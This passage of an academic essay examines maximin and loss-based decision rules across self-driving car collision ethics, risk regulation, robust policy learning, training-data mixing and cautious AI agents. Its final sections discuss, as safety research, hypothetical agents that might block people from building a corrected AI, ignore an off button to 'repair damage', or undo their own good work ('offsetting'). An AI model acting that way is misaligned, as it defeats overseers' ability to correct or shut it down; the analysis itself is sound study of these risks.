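Someone who thought she was equally likely to be any of the five people would have a 0.79 chance of survival if the car swerved and a 0.24 chance if it slowed down. With more pedestrians, her chance of being the passenger could become as small as we like, but maximin would still require the car to slow down. A rational chooser who accepted continuity would switch to swerving once there were enough pedestrians.

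Leben would answer that people behind the veil don't know how many people are in each position. He thinks someone who knew that only 2% of people were paraplegic would discount their interests. Hiding the numbers blocks the calculation, but the car has counted four pedestrians, and each of them would want the people choosing its rule to know that. He also argues that maximin gets self-interested people to cooperate in cases where utilitarian reasoning doesn't, but this doesn't explain why the count should be hidden.

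A defender could instead reject continuity. Daskal (2015), in *Original Position Models, Trade-offs and Continuity*, argues that this seemingly innocuous condition is at the center of the dispute between Harsanyi and Rawls. Someone who rejects it might think, for example, that no gain is worth even a tiny risk of slavery. That view is harder to hold about death on the road, because people accept small risks of death whenever they travel. Leben himself mentions that 210 of about three billion airline passengers died in one year, and that most of us accept this risk for the sake of mobility.

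If a car must hit one of two motorcyclists, and only one is wearing a helmet, the algorithm hits the one with the helmet because she is more likely to survive. The loss rule does the same, since both riders had nearly the same chance of survival before the collision. The writer Jesse Kirkpatrick, whose objection Leben quotes, thinks this choice is unfair to the careful rider and might discourage people from wearing helmets.

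Leben dismisses the worry about incentives, because a helmet is far more likely to save a rider in an ordinary crash than to cause a car to steer toward her in a dilemma. He answers the charge of unfairness by saying that the car doesn't aim to hit or punish anyone. That is true, but the rider with a helmet still bears the risk because she took care. A designer could avoid this by having the car assume the same protection for all riders, but the car would then kill the rider without a helmet more often.

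### When every response costs a life

If every maneuver is certain to kill somebody, the largest loss is the same under all of them, and leximin chooses the one that kills the fewest. Tobey Scharding argues in *Recognize Everyone's Interests* (2021) that it is wrong to kill a smaller group to avoid killing a larger one only because of the numbers, since this disrespects the humanity of the people in the smaller group. She also considers programming the car to protect its passengers, or to show equal concern for everyone's survival. She defends an algorithm that takes account of everyone's interests. It will probably kill fewer people, but it doesn't choose by numbers alone.

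A weighted lottery is one way to get this result. With five people on one side and one on the other, it would give the five a 5/6 chance of being spared and the one a 1/6 chance. Everyone's interests then affect the outcome, whereas under leximin the one person has no chance. But one time in six, five people would die when only one had to. The families of the five might reasonably question whether giving the one person a chance was worth four more deaths.

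### Maximin as one cost among several

A car's planning software usually scores many possible paths and follows the best one. Leben suggests treating the road as a landscape in which the destination pulls the car forward and each possible collision pushes it away. The worse a collision would be for the person most at risk, the stronger the push. He admits that a strong enough pull could overcome the push. The car could then trade a little of the worst-off person's safety for a faster journey, so that person would no longer have absolute priority.

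Maximilian Geisslinger, Franziska Poszler and Markus Lienkamp built a more elaborate planner, which they describe in *An ethical trajectory planning algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2023). For each road user, it multiplies the probability of a collision by the harm the collision would do. It then combines several aims, including lowering the total risk, giving priority to the worst-off, treating people equally and taking account of who is responsible for the danger. It also sets a maximum acceptable risk. They tested it in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios.

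This measure of risk counts only the harm a collision would add, so it is closer to the loss rule than to the level rule. In the ambulance case, it would count the harm from the bump but not the illness.

Suppose a planner treats maximin as only one aim, using a weighted sum of the expected number of deaths and the risk to the person most in danger. In the example with the four pedestrians, slowing down instead of swerving lowers the highest risk of death from 0.99 to 0.95 but adds 2.78 expected deaths. The planner would slow down only if more than 98% of the weight were on the highest risk. With a lower weight it would swerve, which most people would prefer. Simulations can show how different weights shift risk from one person to another, but somebody still has to decide which weights are fair.

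Leben predicted that a utilitarian algorithm would cause fewer collisions overall, but that maximin might cause fewer fatal ones. He proposed comparing them in simulations with millions of encounters. The prediction about fatal collisions isn't obvious, because maximin leads to far more expected deaths than the utilitarian algorithm in the pedestrian example. It would be right only if maximin more often steered cars from deadly collisions toward milder ones.

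### Risk to each kind of road user

Regulators are more likely to ask how a whole fleet changes the risks on the road than to judge a single maneuver. Berkey (2020), in *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic*, notes wide agreement that autonomous vehicles will significantly reduce deaths and injuries. But a lower total could still leave some people in more danger than before.

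In its 2020 report, *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, an expert group appointed by the European Commission recommended that no category of road user, such as pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, should face a greater risk of harm from these vehicles than from conventional driving. This rule counts only losses to groups, measured against present driving, and in effect gives each category a veto over changes that would increase its risk.

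The veto can rule out the option with the fewest deaths. Suppose conventional cars kill 40 occupants, 50 pedestrians and 10 cyclists a year in some region. One automated fleet would kill 10, 49 and 10, and another would kill 15, 30 and 11. The second fleet would save 13 more lives than the first, but it fails the test because one more cyclist would die than with conventional cars. A version that minimized the largest loss would also select the first fleet, which makes no group worse off.

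The result also depends on how regulators measure risk. If automated cars were 20% less likely to hit a pedestrian per mile, but people drove 50% more miles because driving had become easier, pedestrians would be safer per mile but would suffer 20% more collisions. Regulators must also decide whether to compare new vehicles with the human drivers of 2020 or with later drivers, whose cars have better automatic brakes. A category can also hide differences among its members. Pedestrians as a whole may be safer while wheelchair users are in more danger, perhaps because the car's sensors recognize them less reliably.

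A test that uses conventional driving as its baseline permits any inequality that conventional driving has produced. Pedestrians and cyclists already face dangers they do little to create, and the test would allow a fleet that made car occupants much safer but left everyone else's risk unchanged. The expert group addressed this in a separate recommendation to reduce inequalities in vulnerability among road users.

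The main laws on automated driving don't require this test for each category. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for safety principles meant to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make road safety better than it would otherwise be. These aims concern the vehicles and road safety as a whole, so a large gain for occupants could in theory make up for a small loss to cyclists. The second aim also compares road safety with what it would have been without automated vehicles, rather than with present conditions.

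Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving requires the system to put human life first. If the system can't avoid endangering somebody's life, it may not weigh people by their personal characteristics. The European Union's 2022 technical rules for fully automated vehicles contain a similar ban. Weighting chances by remaining years of life would break these rules, and using the patient's prognosis probably would too. The car could still compare how dangerous each collision would be, so in practice it would use something like an h-value that omits age.

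### Fair decisions and unfair totals

Even if each decision is fair, a fleet of cars may distribute risk unfairly. Suppose cars face a thousand emergencies a year in which they must endanger either a passenger or a cyclist. Being endangered would lower the passenger's chance of survival by 0.41 and the cyclist's by 0.40. The loss rule endangers the cyclist every time, so about 400 cyclists die and no passengers do. No single decision looks outrageous, but cyclists bear all the risk because their loss would be 0.01 smaller.

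If there are equal numbers of cyclists and passengers, a regulator who applied the same rule to the two groups would have the cars endanger the cyclist in about 506 of the emergencies and the passenger in the other 494. About 202 people would then die in each group. Total deaths would rise from 400 to 405, but the higher of the two groups' death tolls would fall by almost half. The loss rule had a similar problem when the same two people faced the same choice ten times. Here each cyclist may be a different person, so recording individual losses wouldn't help. The car would have to keep track of each group's losses or sometimes choose at random.

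The European test would allow either policy if human drivers would have killed 600 cyclists and 300 passengers in the same emergencies, because both policies leave both groups safer than before. The test limits how much danger a group can face, but it doesn't determine how groups should share the benefits of safer cars.

Paseau and Saunders (2015), in *Fairness and Aggregation*, describe how two distributions can each be fair in isolation but unfair in aggregate, and how two unfair ones can cancel out. So it matters whether we judge decisions one at a time or by their overall result. *If the Difference Principle Won't Make a Real Difference in Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) applies this to Rawls, arguing that following his difference principle locally isn't enough to make a society fair.

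Prindle Institute (2026) goes further, suggesting that some unfairness in algorithms may be unavoidable. Rawls meant his theory for a society's basic institutions, and a single algorithm isn't one of them. This counts against Leben's use of Rawls to justify a decision about one swerve. It has less force against a national policy for millions of cars running the same software, which works much like a traffic law. A defender could also support the loss rule on other grounds, but the thousand emergencies would still be a problem for her. Before applying the rule, she would have to say whether it should limit the loss suffered by one person in one emergency, by one person over a lifetime of travel, or by cyclists as a group.

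## What changes when a system that learns from data is judged against current practice?

A hospital or company may use its records to learn a new policy, which is a rule for what to do in each situation, such as which patients to treat. The designer usually applies maximin across possible worlds, whereas collision algorithms compare outcomes for different people. Several accounts of how the world works may fit the same records, and the designer wants a policy that does acceptably under all of them. She is unsure about the facts but may be sure what counts as a good result.

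The result being protected is normally an average over everyone the policy affects. Suppose a new policy raises the welfare of 60 patients by 10 points each and lowers that of 40 others by 10 points each. The average rises by 2 points. If this happens in every possible world, the policy counts as safe, although 40 people are worse off. If keeping current practice is an option, the loss rule would reject the policy, because someone loses 10 points under it and no one loses anything under current practice.

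### Three ways to judge a policy

Lei, Sahoo and Wager (2023) define three criteria in *Policy Learning under Biased Sample Selection*. Let V(π, q) be the average result of policy π in world q, and let π₀ be a baseline policy, usually current practice.

- Max-min: choose the policy π that maximizes min_q V(π, q), its result in the world where it does worst.
- Max-min gain: choose the policy π that maximizes min_q [V(π, q) − V(π₀, q)], its smallest improvement on the baseline.
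- Minimax regret: choose the policy π that minimizes max_q [V*(q) − V(π, q)], where V*(q) is the best result any policy could achieve in world q.

Suppose there are two possible worlds and three alternatives to current practice.

| | Good world | Bad world | Lowest result | Smallest gain | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 100 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 50 |
| X | 60 | 25 | 25 | −40 | 90 |
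| Y | 105 | 22 | 22 | 2 | 45 |
| Z | 150 | 18 | 18 | −2 | 7 |

Max-min selects X, which loses 40 points in the good world and gains 5 in the bad one. Max-min gain selects Y, the only alternative that beats current practice in both worlds. Minimax regret selects Z, which is 50 points better than current practice in the good world and 2 points worse in the bad one.

None of the three criteria uses probabilities. Someone who maximized the expected result would choose Z if the probability of the good world were above about 8%, X if it were below about 6%, and Y only in between. Y is attractive mainly to someone who has to promise that the change won't make things worse.

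Max-min gain resembles the loss rule, with worlds in place of people, but it compares each policy with what current practice would produce in the same world. That baseline is closer to doing nothing than to the status quo. Suppose the average result today is 100. The largest loss from that level is 80 under current practice, 75 under X, 78 under Y and 82 under Z, so minimizing the largest loss selects X, as max-min does. The two rules agree because today's result is the same in every world, just as the loss and level rules agree when everyone starts equal.

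Lei and colleagues note that many people find max-min too pessimistic, because it concentrates on worlds in which every policy does badly. Subtracting the baseline's result in each world removes much of the loss that no policy could prevent. The regret rule removed Dee's unavoidable loss in a similar way.

Economists who study policy choice have mostly preferred regret, according to Opocher's *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026). He suggests thinking of the largest regret as the most a government might have to pay if it had to compensate everyone it wrongly treated or wrongly left untreated. But he warns that the guarantee applies to the method's average performance over all the samples a researcher might have drawn, so a minister can't use it to judge the recommendation from one particular sample. The worst cases that theorists use in their proofs are also often implausible in practice.

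### Never worse than current practice

*Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2016) applies max-min gain to long sequences of decisions, such as how a company manages its inventory. The company uses past data to build a simulator and to set limits on how wrong it could be about each action in each situation. The possible worlds are all those within these limits. The goal is to find the policy whose smallest improvement on the baseline across these worlds is largest.

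The baseline scores zero in every world because it is compared with itself. The best available score therefore can't be negative, so the chosen policy's expected return is at least as high as the baseline's in every world considered. This guarantee doesn't apply if the real world isn't one of those considered.

A more common test compares the new policy's worst result with the baseline's best. Petrik and colleagues show that this test can reject a policy that is always better than the baseline. In one example, the new policy returns 11 or −9, depending on an unknown fact, and the baseline returns 10 or −10, depending on the same fact. The new policy is ahead by 1 in both cases, but it fails the test because −9 is less than 10, and the baseline would fail against itself because −10 is also less than 10.

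*Robust Policy Optimization with Baseline Guarantees* (Chow, Petrik and Ghavamzadeh 2018) describes four methods that trade computing time against caution. The simplest lowers the reward for every uncertain action, as if any mistake could lose the company the best possible future. It then adopts the new policy only if that policy still scores higher than the baseline. The other three methods take more computing but are more likely to find an acceptable policy other than the baseline. Accepting or rejecting the new policy as a whole also wastes good data. If the simulator is accurate for most customers and poor for a few, minimizing baseline regret allows the company to use the new policy for the first group and current practice for the second.

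The best policy may have to choose between actions at random. Suppose one action beats the baseline by 1 in the first world and ties with it in the second, while another ties in the first and beats it by 1 in the second. Neither action guarantees any improvement, but tossing a coin between them guarantees an average improvement of ½. In the earlier example, using X one time in sixteen and Y the rest of the time would raise the guaranteed gain from 2 to about 2.2. This guarantee applies to the average over many tosses, so on any single occasion the company might still use X in the good world and lose 40.

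Petrik and colleagues prove that finding the best policy is also NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time. Even finding the worst world for one given policy is NP-hard, because the same world determines the returns of both the policy and the baseline. The problem becomes much easier if the company knows exactly what the baseline does, because the baseline's return is then the same in every world and max-min gain reduces to ordinary max-min.

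The practical algorithm assumes that the simulator makes no errors in its predictions about the actions current practice would take. This is often reasonable, because most of the data come from those actions, but the algorithm's guarantee no longer covers worlds where those predictions are wrong.

One test of the algorithm used a simulated website, where the baseline ignored how satisfied each customer was. With little data, trusting the simulator completely could produce a policy much worse than the baseline, while the algorithm reliably improved on the baseline. In a second test, a battery owner bought and sold electricity at uncertain prices, and the baseline sorted prices into three levels instead of ten. The algorithm did best in most cases, although these results are averages of only five runs.

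### When nobody knows whether a treatment helps

Many policy choices are about whether to treat a given kind of person. Suppose the evidence about some group of unemployed people is consistent with average earnings of $8,000 to $16,000 a year with job training, and $9,000 to $13,000 without it. Training could then lower their average earnings by as much as $5,000 or raise them by as much as $7,000.

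| | If the group gets no training now | If the group gets training now |
|---|---|---|
| Max-min | Don't train | Stop training |
| Max-min gain | Don't train | Keep training |
| Minimax regret | Train | Keep training |

Max-min compares $8,000 with $9,000. Minimax regret compares the $5,000 that training could cost with the $7,000 that withholding it could cost. Max-min gain keeps the government's current policy, because any change could make things worse.

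Lei and colleagues derive exact versions of these rules for a trial whose volunteers may not be typical of the population. They assume that unrecorded traits can raise or lower a person's chance of joining the trial by at most some factor. If the factor is 1, all three rules choose the same policy. As the factor grows, the range of possible effects widens, so max-min gain requires a higher estimated effect to start a treatment and a lower one to stop it. If the estimate is between these two thresholds for every kind of person, max-min gain keeps the current policy. The threshold for minimax regret is exactly halfway between them.

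In one simulation, treatment helped most people but hurt many members of a hidden minority, which made up 20% of the trial. A policy based on the trial results with no added caution did well when the minority made up less than 30% of the population. When the minority's share was higher, more cautious policies did better.

A similar problem arises when the data don't come from a trial. People who sign up for training may be more motivated than those who don't, and motivation is rarely recorded. In *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026) assume a limit on how much unrecorded traits can change a person's odds of getting the treatment. With no treatment as the baseline, their max-min gain rule treats a group only if its lowest possible result with treatment is better than its highest possible result without. The same reasoning works for any baseline, so the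 rule keeps the current decision wherever the treatment's effect could be either good or bad.

Somebody has to choose the limit on how much unrecorded traits can matter. Jin and colleagues leave out each recorded trait in turn, see how far the estimated odds move, and assume that the unrecorded traits matter about as much. This is a sensible guide, but an unrecorded trait could still move the odds more than any recorded one.

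In data from a well-known American study of job training, a policy that ignored unrecorded traits would have trained nearly everyone. The robust policy became more selective as the limit grew, favoring people with more education but lower previous earnings. In data on Head Start, a preschool program for poor families, the ordinary method enrolled no children, while the robust method gave priority to children from families with lower incomes and less educated mothers.

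The Head Start result presumably comes from max-min, which Jin and colleagues also study, because max-min gain with no enrollment as its baseline couldn't have produced it in theory. Max-min gain uses the lowest possible effect of enrolling a child, which is never higher than the ordinary estimate, so if the ordinary estimate doesn't justify enrolling anyone, max-min gain doesn't either. Both criteria are robust to the same uncertainty, but max-min can recommend expanding a program that max-min gain would leave closed.

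### Harm caused and benefit forgone

The criteria so far count a death that a doctor causes and a death she fails to prevent as equally bad. Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang (2023), in *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities*, let a decision-maker weigh the two differently. They sort patients into four types: those whom treatment would save, those whom it would kill, those who would survive either way and those who would die either way.

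Even a perfect randomized trial can't show how many patients a treatment saves and how many it kills, because nobody sees the same patient both treated and untreated. Suppose 60 out of 100 similar patients survive without treatment and 70 survive with it. Treatment might save 10 and kill nobody, or it might save 40 and kill 30. A doctor who weighs the two kinds of death equally doesn't need to know which, since treatment saves 10 more patients than it kills either way. But if she counts a death she causes as one and a half times as bad as one she fails to prevent, the value of treating all 100 could be anywhere from 10 to −5.

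Whether she should treat these patients then depends on the baseline. If the baseline is to treat nobody, she shouldn't treat them, because treatment could be worse by 5. If it is to treat everybody, she should keep treating them, because stopping could be worse by 10. She should also treat them under minimax regret, since 5 is less than 10.

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to right heart catheterization, in which doctors insert a tube into the artery leading to the lungs to help with diagnosis. Their data covered 5,735 intensive-care patients, 2,184 of whom had the procedure. They estimated that it raised the share of patients who died within 30 days by 4.5 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.2. Some patients might still benefit, so they looked for simple decision trees to identify them. They varied the weight given to causing a death from half to twice the weight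 given to preventing one.

| Who gets the catheter | Patients denied a useful procedure, at most | Patients given a harmful one, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Almost nobody | 25% | Almost none |
| Patients chosen with equal weights | Over 18% | 6% |
| Almost everybody | Almost none | 30% |

These are worst cases, and the true shares could be much lower. The estimates of overall deaths are more definite. Using the catheter on almost everyone led to the most deaths, but using it on almost nobody also led to more deaths than the equal-weights policy. A doctor who gives extra weight to avoiding harm therefore accepts some additional deaths overall to cause fewer herself. The estimates assume that the records include everything that affected both whether doctors used the catheter and whether patients survived. Jin and colleagues relax this kind of assumption.

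As with the flu vaccine, the loss rule offers no support for the extra weight, which has to rest on a view like Kamm's.

### Groups in the training data

The "worst" case can also be the group in the training data on which a system has the largest error. For example, someone training a language model might want to limit its error on the kind of text it handles worst. She can do this by giving more weight to whichever kind currently has the largest error as she continues training, a method called group distributionally robust optimization.

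Minimizing a model's largest error works badly if some text is unpredictable. Suppose the model's error is 5.0 on lists of serial numbers, where no model could get below 4.9, and 2.0 on computer code, where a good model could reach 1.2. Training would then focus on the serial numbers, where there is almost nothing to learn.

Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, dealt with this by measuring "excess" error, the amount by which a model's error is greater than that of a reference model. If the reference model's errors are 4.9 on serial numbers and 1.5 on code, the excess is 0.1 for serial numbers and 0.5 for code, so the training shifts toward code. The objective is

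min_θ max_α Σᵢ αᵢ (ℓᵢ(θ) − ℓᵢ(ref))

where θ stands for the model's parameters, ℓᵢ is the average error on text of kind i, and the weights αᵢ add up to 1. The maximum puts all the weight on the kind of text with the largest excess. In practice, the algorithm moves the weights gradually and counts a negative excess on any piece of a word as zero, much as the losses-only version of the loss rule ignores gains.

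Xie and colleagues first trained a reference model with 280 million parameters on the existing mixture of texts. They then trained a second model of the same size while shifting the mixture's weights toward text with a large excess loss. Finally, they discarded the second model and trained a model with 8 billion parameters in the ordinary way, using the average of those weights for the new mixture.

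On the Pile, a public collection of 22 kinds of text, this reweighting raised the share of general web pages from 11% to 61% and cut the share of scientific papers from the arXiv repository from 11% to 0.4%. The large model's error still fell on every kind of text, including those whose share was cut. Xie and colleagues suggest that a model needs few examples of very predictable text and can learn little from very unpredictable text, while training on the text in between helps with everything else. Average accuracy on question-answering and similar tasks rose by 6.5 percentage points, and the model matched the old mixture's accuracy in 2.6 times fewer training steps. Finding the weights took 8% of the computing needed to train the large model.

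These results are evidence that excess error is a useful guide for mixing data. They don't show that the final model protects its worst-served group, because that model wasn't trained with a maximin objective. The weights also depended on the size of the small models. When those models had 1 billion parameters instead of 280 million, the method favored a different collection of web text. Later work on data mixtures has often dropped the worst-case objective. RegMix (2024), for instance, trains many small models on different mixtures and uses a regression to predict which mixture will do best.

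When a reference model does badly on a group, excess error doesn't distinguish between a group that is hard to predict and one that the model's training neglected. This weakness matters more when the groups are people. Suppose a speech recognition system gets 5% of words wrong for speakers with a common accent and 20% for speakers with a rare one. A developer can replace it with system S or system T.

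| Words wrong | Common accent | Rare accent | Largest error | Largest excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current system | 5% | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| S | 4% | 19% | 19% | −1 |
| T | 6% | 9% | 9% | 1 |

S wins on excess error because it improves on the current system by 1 point for both groups. But T shows that the rare accent isn't inherently hard to understand. Judging systems by their largest absolute error gives the better answer here, though it gave the worse one for serial numbers. Minimax regret handles both cases because it compares each group's error with the best that any available system achieves. T leaves the first group 2 points short of its best result, while S leaves the second group 10 points short, so T wins. However, a developer who has only built systems like the current one has no T to compare with and won't know that 9% is possible.

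### Safety or stagnation

Keeping current practice wherever the evidence is unclear can prevent the evidence from improving. In the simplest version of the method that Petrik and colleagues use, the possible error for an action shrinks with the square root of the number of times it appears in the data, so halving the error takes four times as many observations. If current practice never takes an action, waiting adds no observations of it. The website experiment avoided this problem because its data came from a policy that acted at random, which few companies would try on real customers.

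One solution is to accept a small possible loss. If the decision-maker in the first example allows a policy to fall 2 points below the baseline in the worst world, she can choose Z and might gain 50. She has to set the allowance herself, and it can reasonably be larger if she is more confident that that world is unlikely.

Another option is to run a small trial. Suppose a new treatment could lower a patient's welfare by at most 5 points. If a hospital gives it to a random 1% of patients, the average over all patients can fall by no more than 0.05. This average loss is small because it is spread over everyone, but each patient in the trial may lose the full 5 points, so the hospital has good reason to ask for their consent. Jin and colleagues also consider letting people choose whether to take part in a program when the evidence is too weak to assign them. People often know things about themselves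 that the records leave out.

### When current practice discriminates

Suppose a lender has long lent in one district and refused to lend in another because of its residents' race. The evidence is the same in both districts and suggests that a loan would change a typical applicant's welfare by between −2 and 8 points. Under max-min gain with current practice as the baseline, the lender keeps lending in the first district and refusing in the second, and the only reason for the difference is that the lender already treats the two groups differently.

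In reality the evidence would probably be weaker for the second district, since nobody there has had a loan to repay. The discrimination then creates the uncertainty that leads the rule to continue it. Minimax regret would lend in both districts, because a loan could leave an applicant 2 points worse off than a refusal, while a refusal could leave her 8 points worse off than a loan.

A designer can keep max-min gain and change the baseline, for example by treating applicants in the second district as if the lender had always accepted them on the same terms as those in the first. The Supreme Court did something similar when it refused to measure retrogression from an unconstitutional districting plan. But the designer must then judge which parts of current practice are unjust, and can't learn that from the data.

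Adding a guarantee for each group can block a change that would raise average welfare. Suppose a city gives all 100 places in a training program to residents of its northern half, and each place would do twice as much good in the southern half. Moving 50 places south would raise the city's average welfare in every possible world, so a guarantee that this average won't fall allows the move. If the designer also promises that neither half's average will fall, she can't move any places, since that would take from the north a benefit it has only because the city excluded the south.

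## Should an AI agent avoid the worst loss when it is unsure what people value?

The designer of an AI agent can be unsure about values as well as facts, whereas a designer who learns a policy from records may be unsure only about the facts. She may have several candidate utility functions, each of which gives every outcome a number, and not know which best describes what people care about. An agent that single-mindedly pursued the wrong one could destroy much of what people care about.

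One response is to limit how much the agent changes. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, look for a general definition of "low impact" that would keep a powerful AI from altering the world extensively, even if its goal were dangerous. Maximin supplies a possible definition. The designer first adjusts every candidate so that the expected result of shutting the agent down scores zero. The agent then chooses the policy π that maximizes

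min_v E[v(π)]

where v ranges over the candidates and E[v(π)] is the policy's expected score on candidate v. Shutting down is always possible and scores zero on every candidate, so the chosen policy can't have a negative expected score on any of them.

This is the signed version of the loss rule with values in place of people. Its baseline is doing nothing, not the status quo.

### Learning while staying cautious

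Suppose there are two candidates and three possible outcomes.

| | Score if the first candidate is right | Score if the second is right | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome A | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Outcome B | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Compromise | 3 | 3 | 3 |

An agent that can't learn anything more chooses the compromise. But suppose it can first ask people a question, and their answer will point to the right candidate 75% of the time. If it commits to bringing about A or B depending on the answer, its expected score is 0.75 × 5 = 3.75, whichever candidate is right. This beats the compromise, as would asking any question with an accuracy above 60%. The agent only needs to know how people would answer in each case, not how likely each candidate is to be right.

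The agent has to make this commitment before it hears the answer. If it reapplies the rule after hearing it, the answer is a fixed fact and both candidates are still possible. Outcome A would then score 0 if the second candidate were right, so the agent would return to the compromise and the answer would not have changed its choice.

The drawback of evaluating policies in advance is that the guarantee that no value will lose holds only on average, given what the agent knew at the time. Suppose a plan would raise the first candidate's score by 20 and lower the second's by 10 in one kind of world, and do the reverse in another. If the agent considers the two kinds of world equally likely, it goes ahead because each candidate gains 5 on average. But people who already know which kind of world they live in can see that one of the values will lose 10. To protect them, the designer would have to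 give the agent everything they know before it evaluates its plans, and nobody can write all of that down. The more she includes, the less the agent can learn from later observations.

### Values that block or dominate

The rule can also paralyze the agent. If the candidates include both a utility function and its exact opposite, anything that raises one lowers the other. For example, if one candidate favors more forest and another favors less, the agent must leave the expected area of forest unchanged. It can still take actions that don't affect the forest, but a powerful agent would find few of those.

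Even when the agent can improve every candidate value, it may spend nearly all its effort on the one that is hardest to improve. Suppose it has ten hours, and each hour raises either the first of two values by 5 points or the second by 0.1. To make the lower score as high as possible, it spends 9.8 hours on the second value and 12 minutes on the first, which raises both by about 1 point. An even split would have raised them by 25 and 0.5 points.

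This result depends on an arbitrary choice of units. If the designer multiplies the second value's scores by 100, an hour's work raises its score by 10, and the agent gives it only 3 hours and 20 minutes. Setting every candidate to zero at shutdown determines which plans count as a loss, whatever the units, but not how to compare a gain on one value with a gain on another, so the designer needs a further reason for her choice of scale.

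If one candidate is mistaken, and people would eventually notice and build a new AI without the mistake, the agent might try to stop them because the outcome would be worse by the mistaken value. The baseline gives some protection, since the expected result of shutting down already includes whatever people would go on to build. But the rule prevents the agent from doing worse than this baseline by the new AI's values only if those values are also among the candidates.

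A designer who wants the agent to do something useful can add a task to the rule. If u measures success at the task and is also zero at shutdown, the agent maximizes

ε E[u(π)] + min_v E[v(π)]

where ε is a small positive number. Since shutting down scores zero, the chosen policy can't lower any candidate by more than ε times what it achieves on the task. With ε at 0.01 and a task worth 500 points, no value can lose more than 5 in expectation.

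This agent won't necessarily stop when someone presses its off button. Suppose it has lowered the score of some value by 4 points to do its task, and then takes the button press as evidence that the task was a mistake. Under the rule, it must now raise the lowest score, so it may try to repair the damage instead of shutting down. That could be dangerous, because people usually press an off button when they no longer trust the machine's judgment.

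### A softer version

Strict maximin gives no weight to gains above the lowest score. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches*, tested several ways of giving them some. Their most successful rule, "split-function exp-log loss aversion" or SFELLA, converts the score x on each value into

f(x) = ln(x + 1) if x is above 0, and 1 − e^(−x) otherwise

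and then adds up the results.

| Score on one value | −10 | −3 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After conversion | −22,025 | −19.1 | −1.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 2.4 |

A loss of 3 counts almost fourteen times as much as a gain of 3. The curve has no kink at zero, so very small gains and losses count about equally, and the gap widens as they grow. The number of values that gain also matters, unlike under maximin. If one value loses 3 points, gains of 3 on fourteen others outweigh it.

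Smith and colleagues required doing nothing to score zero both before and after the conversion, so that the sign of a result shows whether it is better or worse than doing nothing. Adding a constant to the formula would not change the agent's choices, but moving the point from which x is measured could, because the curve is much steeper below zero.

They compared SFELLA with a plain sum and with an earlier "thresholded" rule, under which the agent first brings its safety score up to a set level and only then pursues its task. The tests used four small grid worlds. In two of them, the agent carried bottles along a corridor and might drop one on the way. Dropped bottles broke in one version, while in the other the agent could pick them up. In Sokoban, the agent had to move a box out of its path, either by pushing it into a corner, where it would stay stuck, or by taking a longer route that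 kept the move reversible. In Doors, the quickest path led through doors that the agent was supposed to close behind it.

Each agent trained for 5,000 rounds, and the researchers repeated each test 100 times. These are the average scores during training, which combine success at the task with penalties for damage.

| | SFELLA | Thresholded rule | Plain sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable bottles | 6.54 | 1.81 | 1.48 |
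| Unbreakable bottles | 27.99 | 27.09 | 28.76 |
| Doors | 4.38 | 3.87 | −0.47 |
| Sokoban | −10.29 | 10.76 | −14.97 |

SFELLA did much better than the thresholded rule with breakable bottles and much worse in Sokoban. The plain sum did slightly better than both when the agent could undo its mistakes. After training, the best of the new rules performed about as well as the thresholded rule, so SFELLA's advantage came from making fewer mistakes while learning. The advantage with breakable bottles disappeared when the researchers applied the curve to each reward as it arrived instead of to the agent's estimates of its long-run reward.

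SFELLA failed in Sokoban largely because of the scale of the safety scores. When Smith and colleagues multiplied those scores by 10, its result rose from −10.29 to 10.92, slightly above the thresholded rule's. But the same change lowered its result in the breakable bottles environment from 6.54 to 4.44. A designer would therefore have to tune the scale for each environment, much as she would have to tune a threshold.

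The steep curve also creates a negative version of Robert Nozick's "utility monster", who gets so much more out of resources than anyone else that utilitarians would have to give him everything. SFELLA limits the original monster's power by shrinking large gains, but it greatly magnifies large losses, so a loss of 10 on one value can outweigh gains of 3 on more than 15,000 others. This problem becomes more likely as the designer adds values. If a plan has a 1% chance of badly hurting any given value, and these chances are independent, there is a 63% chance that it will badly hurt at least one value out of a hundred. The agent could ask people for advice whenever the curve rejects a plan that a plain sum would accept, though with a hundred values it might be asking most of the time.

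### Three baselines for side effects

Researchers have found that penalizing an agent for side effects, such as breaking a vase on the way to a door, can make it behave strangely if the penalty measures change from the wrong baseline. *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability* (2018), by Victoria Krakovna and colleagues, compared three baselines. The penalty grew as the agent made it harder to reach states that it could have reached from the baseline.

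| Baseline | What the agent compares the world with | Problem in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent began | It stopped changes that had nothing to do with it |
| Inaction | The world if the agent had never acted | It undid its own good work |
| Stepwise inaction | The world if the agent had skipped only its latest action | It avoided both of these problems |

In one test, a conveyor belt carried a plate of sushi to a hungry customer while the agent walked to a goal elsewhere. When the agent used the starting state as its baseline, it took the sushi off the belt because the customer eating it would be an irreversible change. The loss rule also measures from the starting state, so it too tends to resist harmful changes, whoever causes them. This is desirable when the agent prevents a disease, but less so when it stops someone from eating.

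In another test, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. With inaction as the baseline, the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing. Krakovna and colleagues call this "offsetting".

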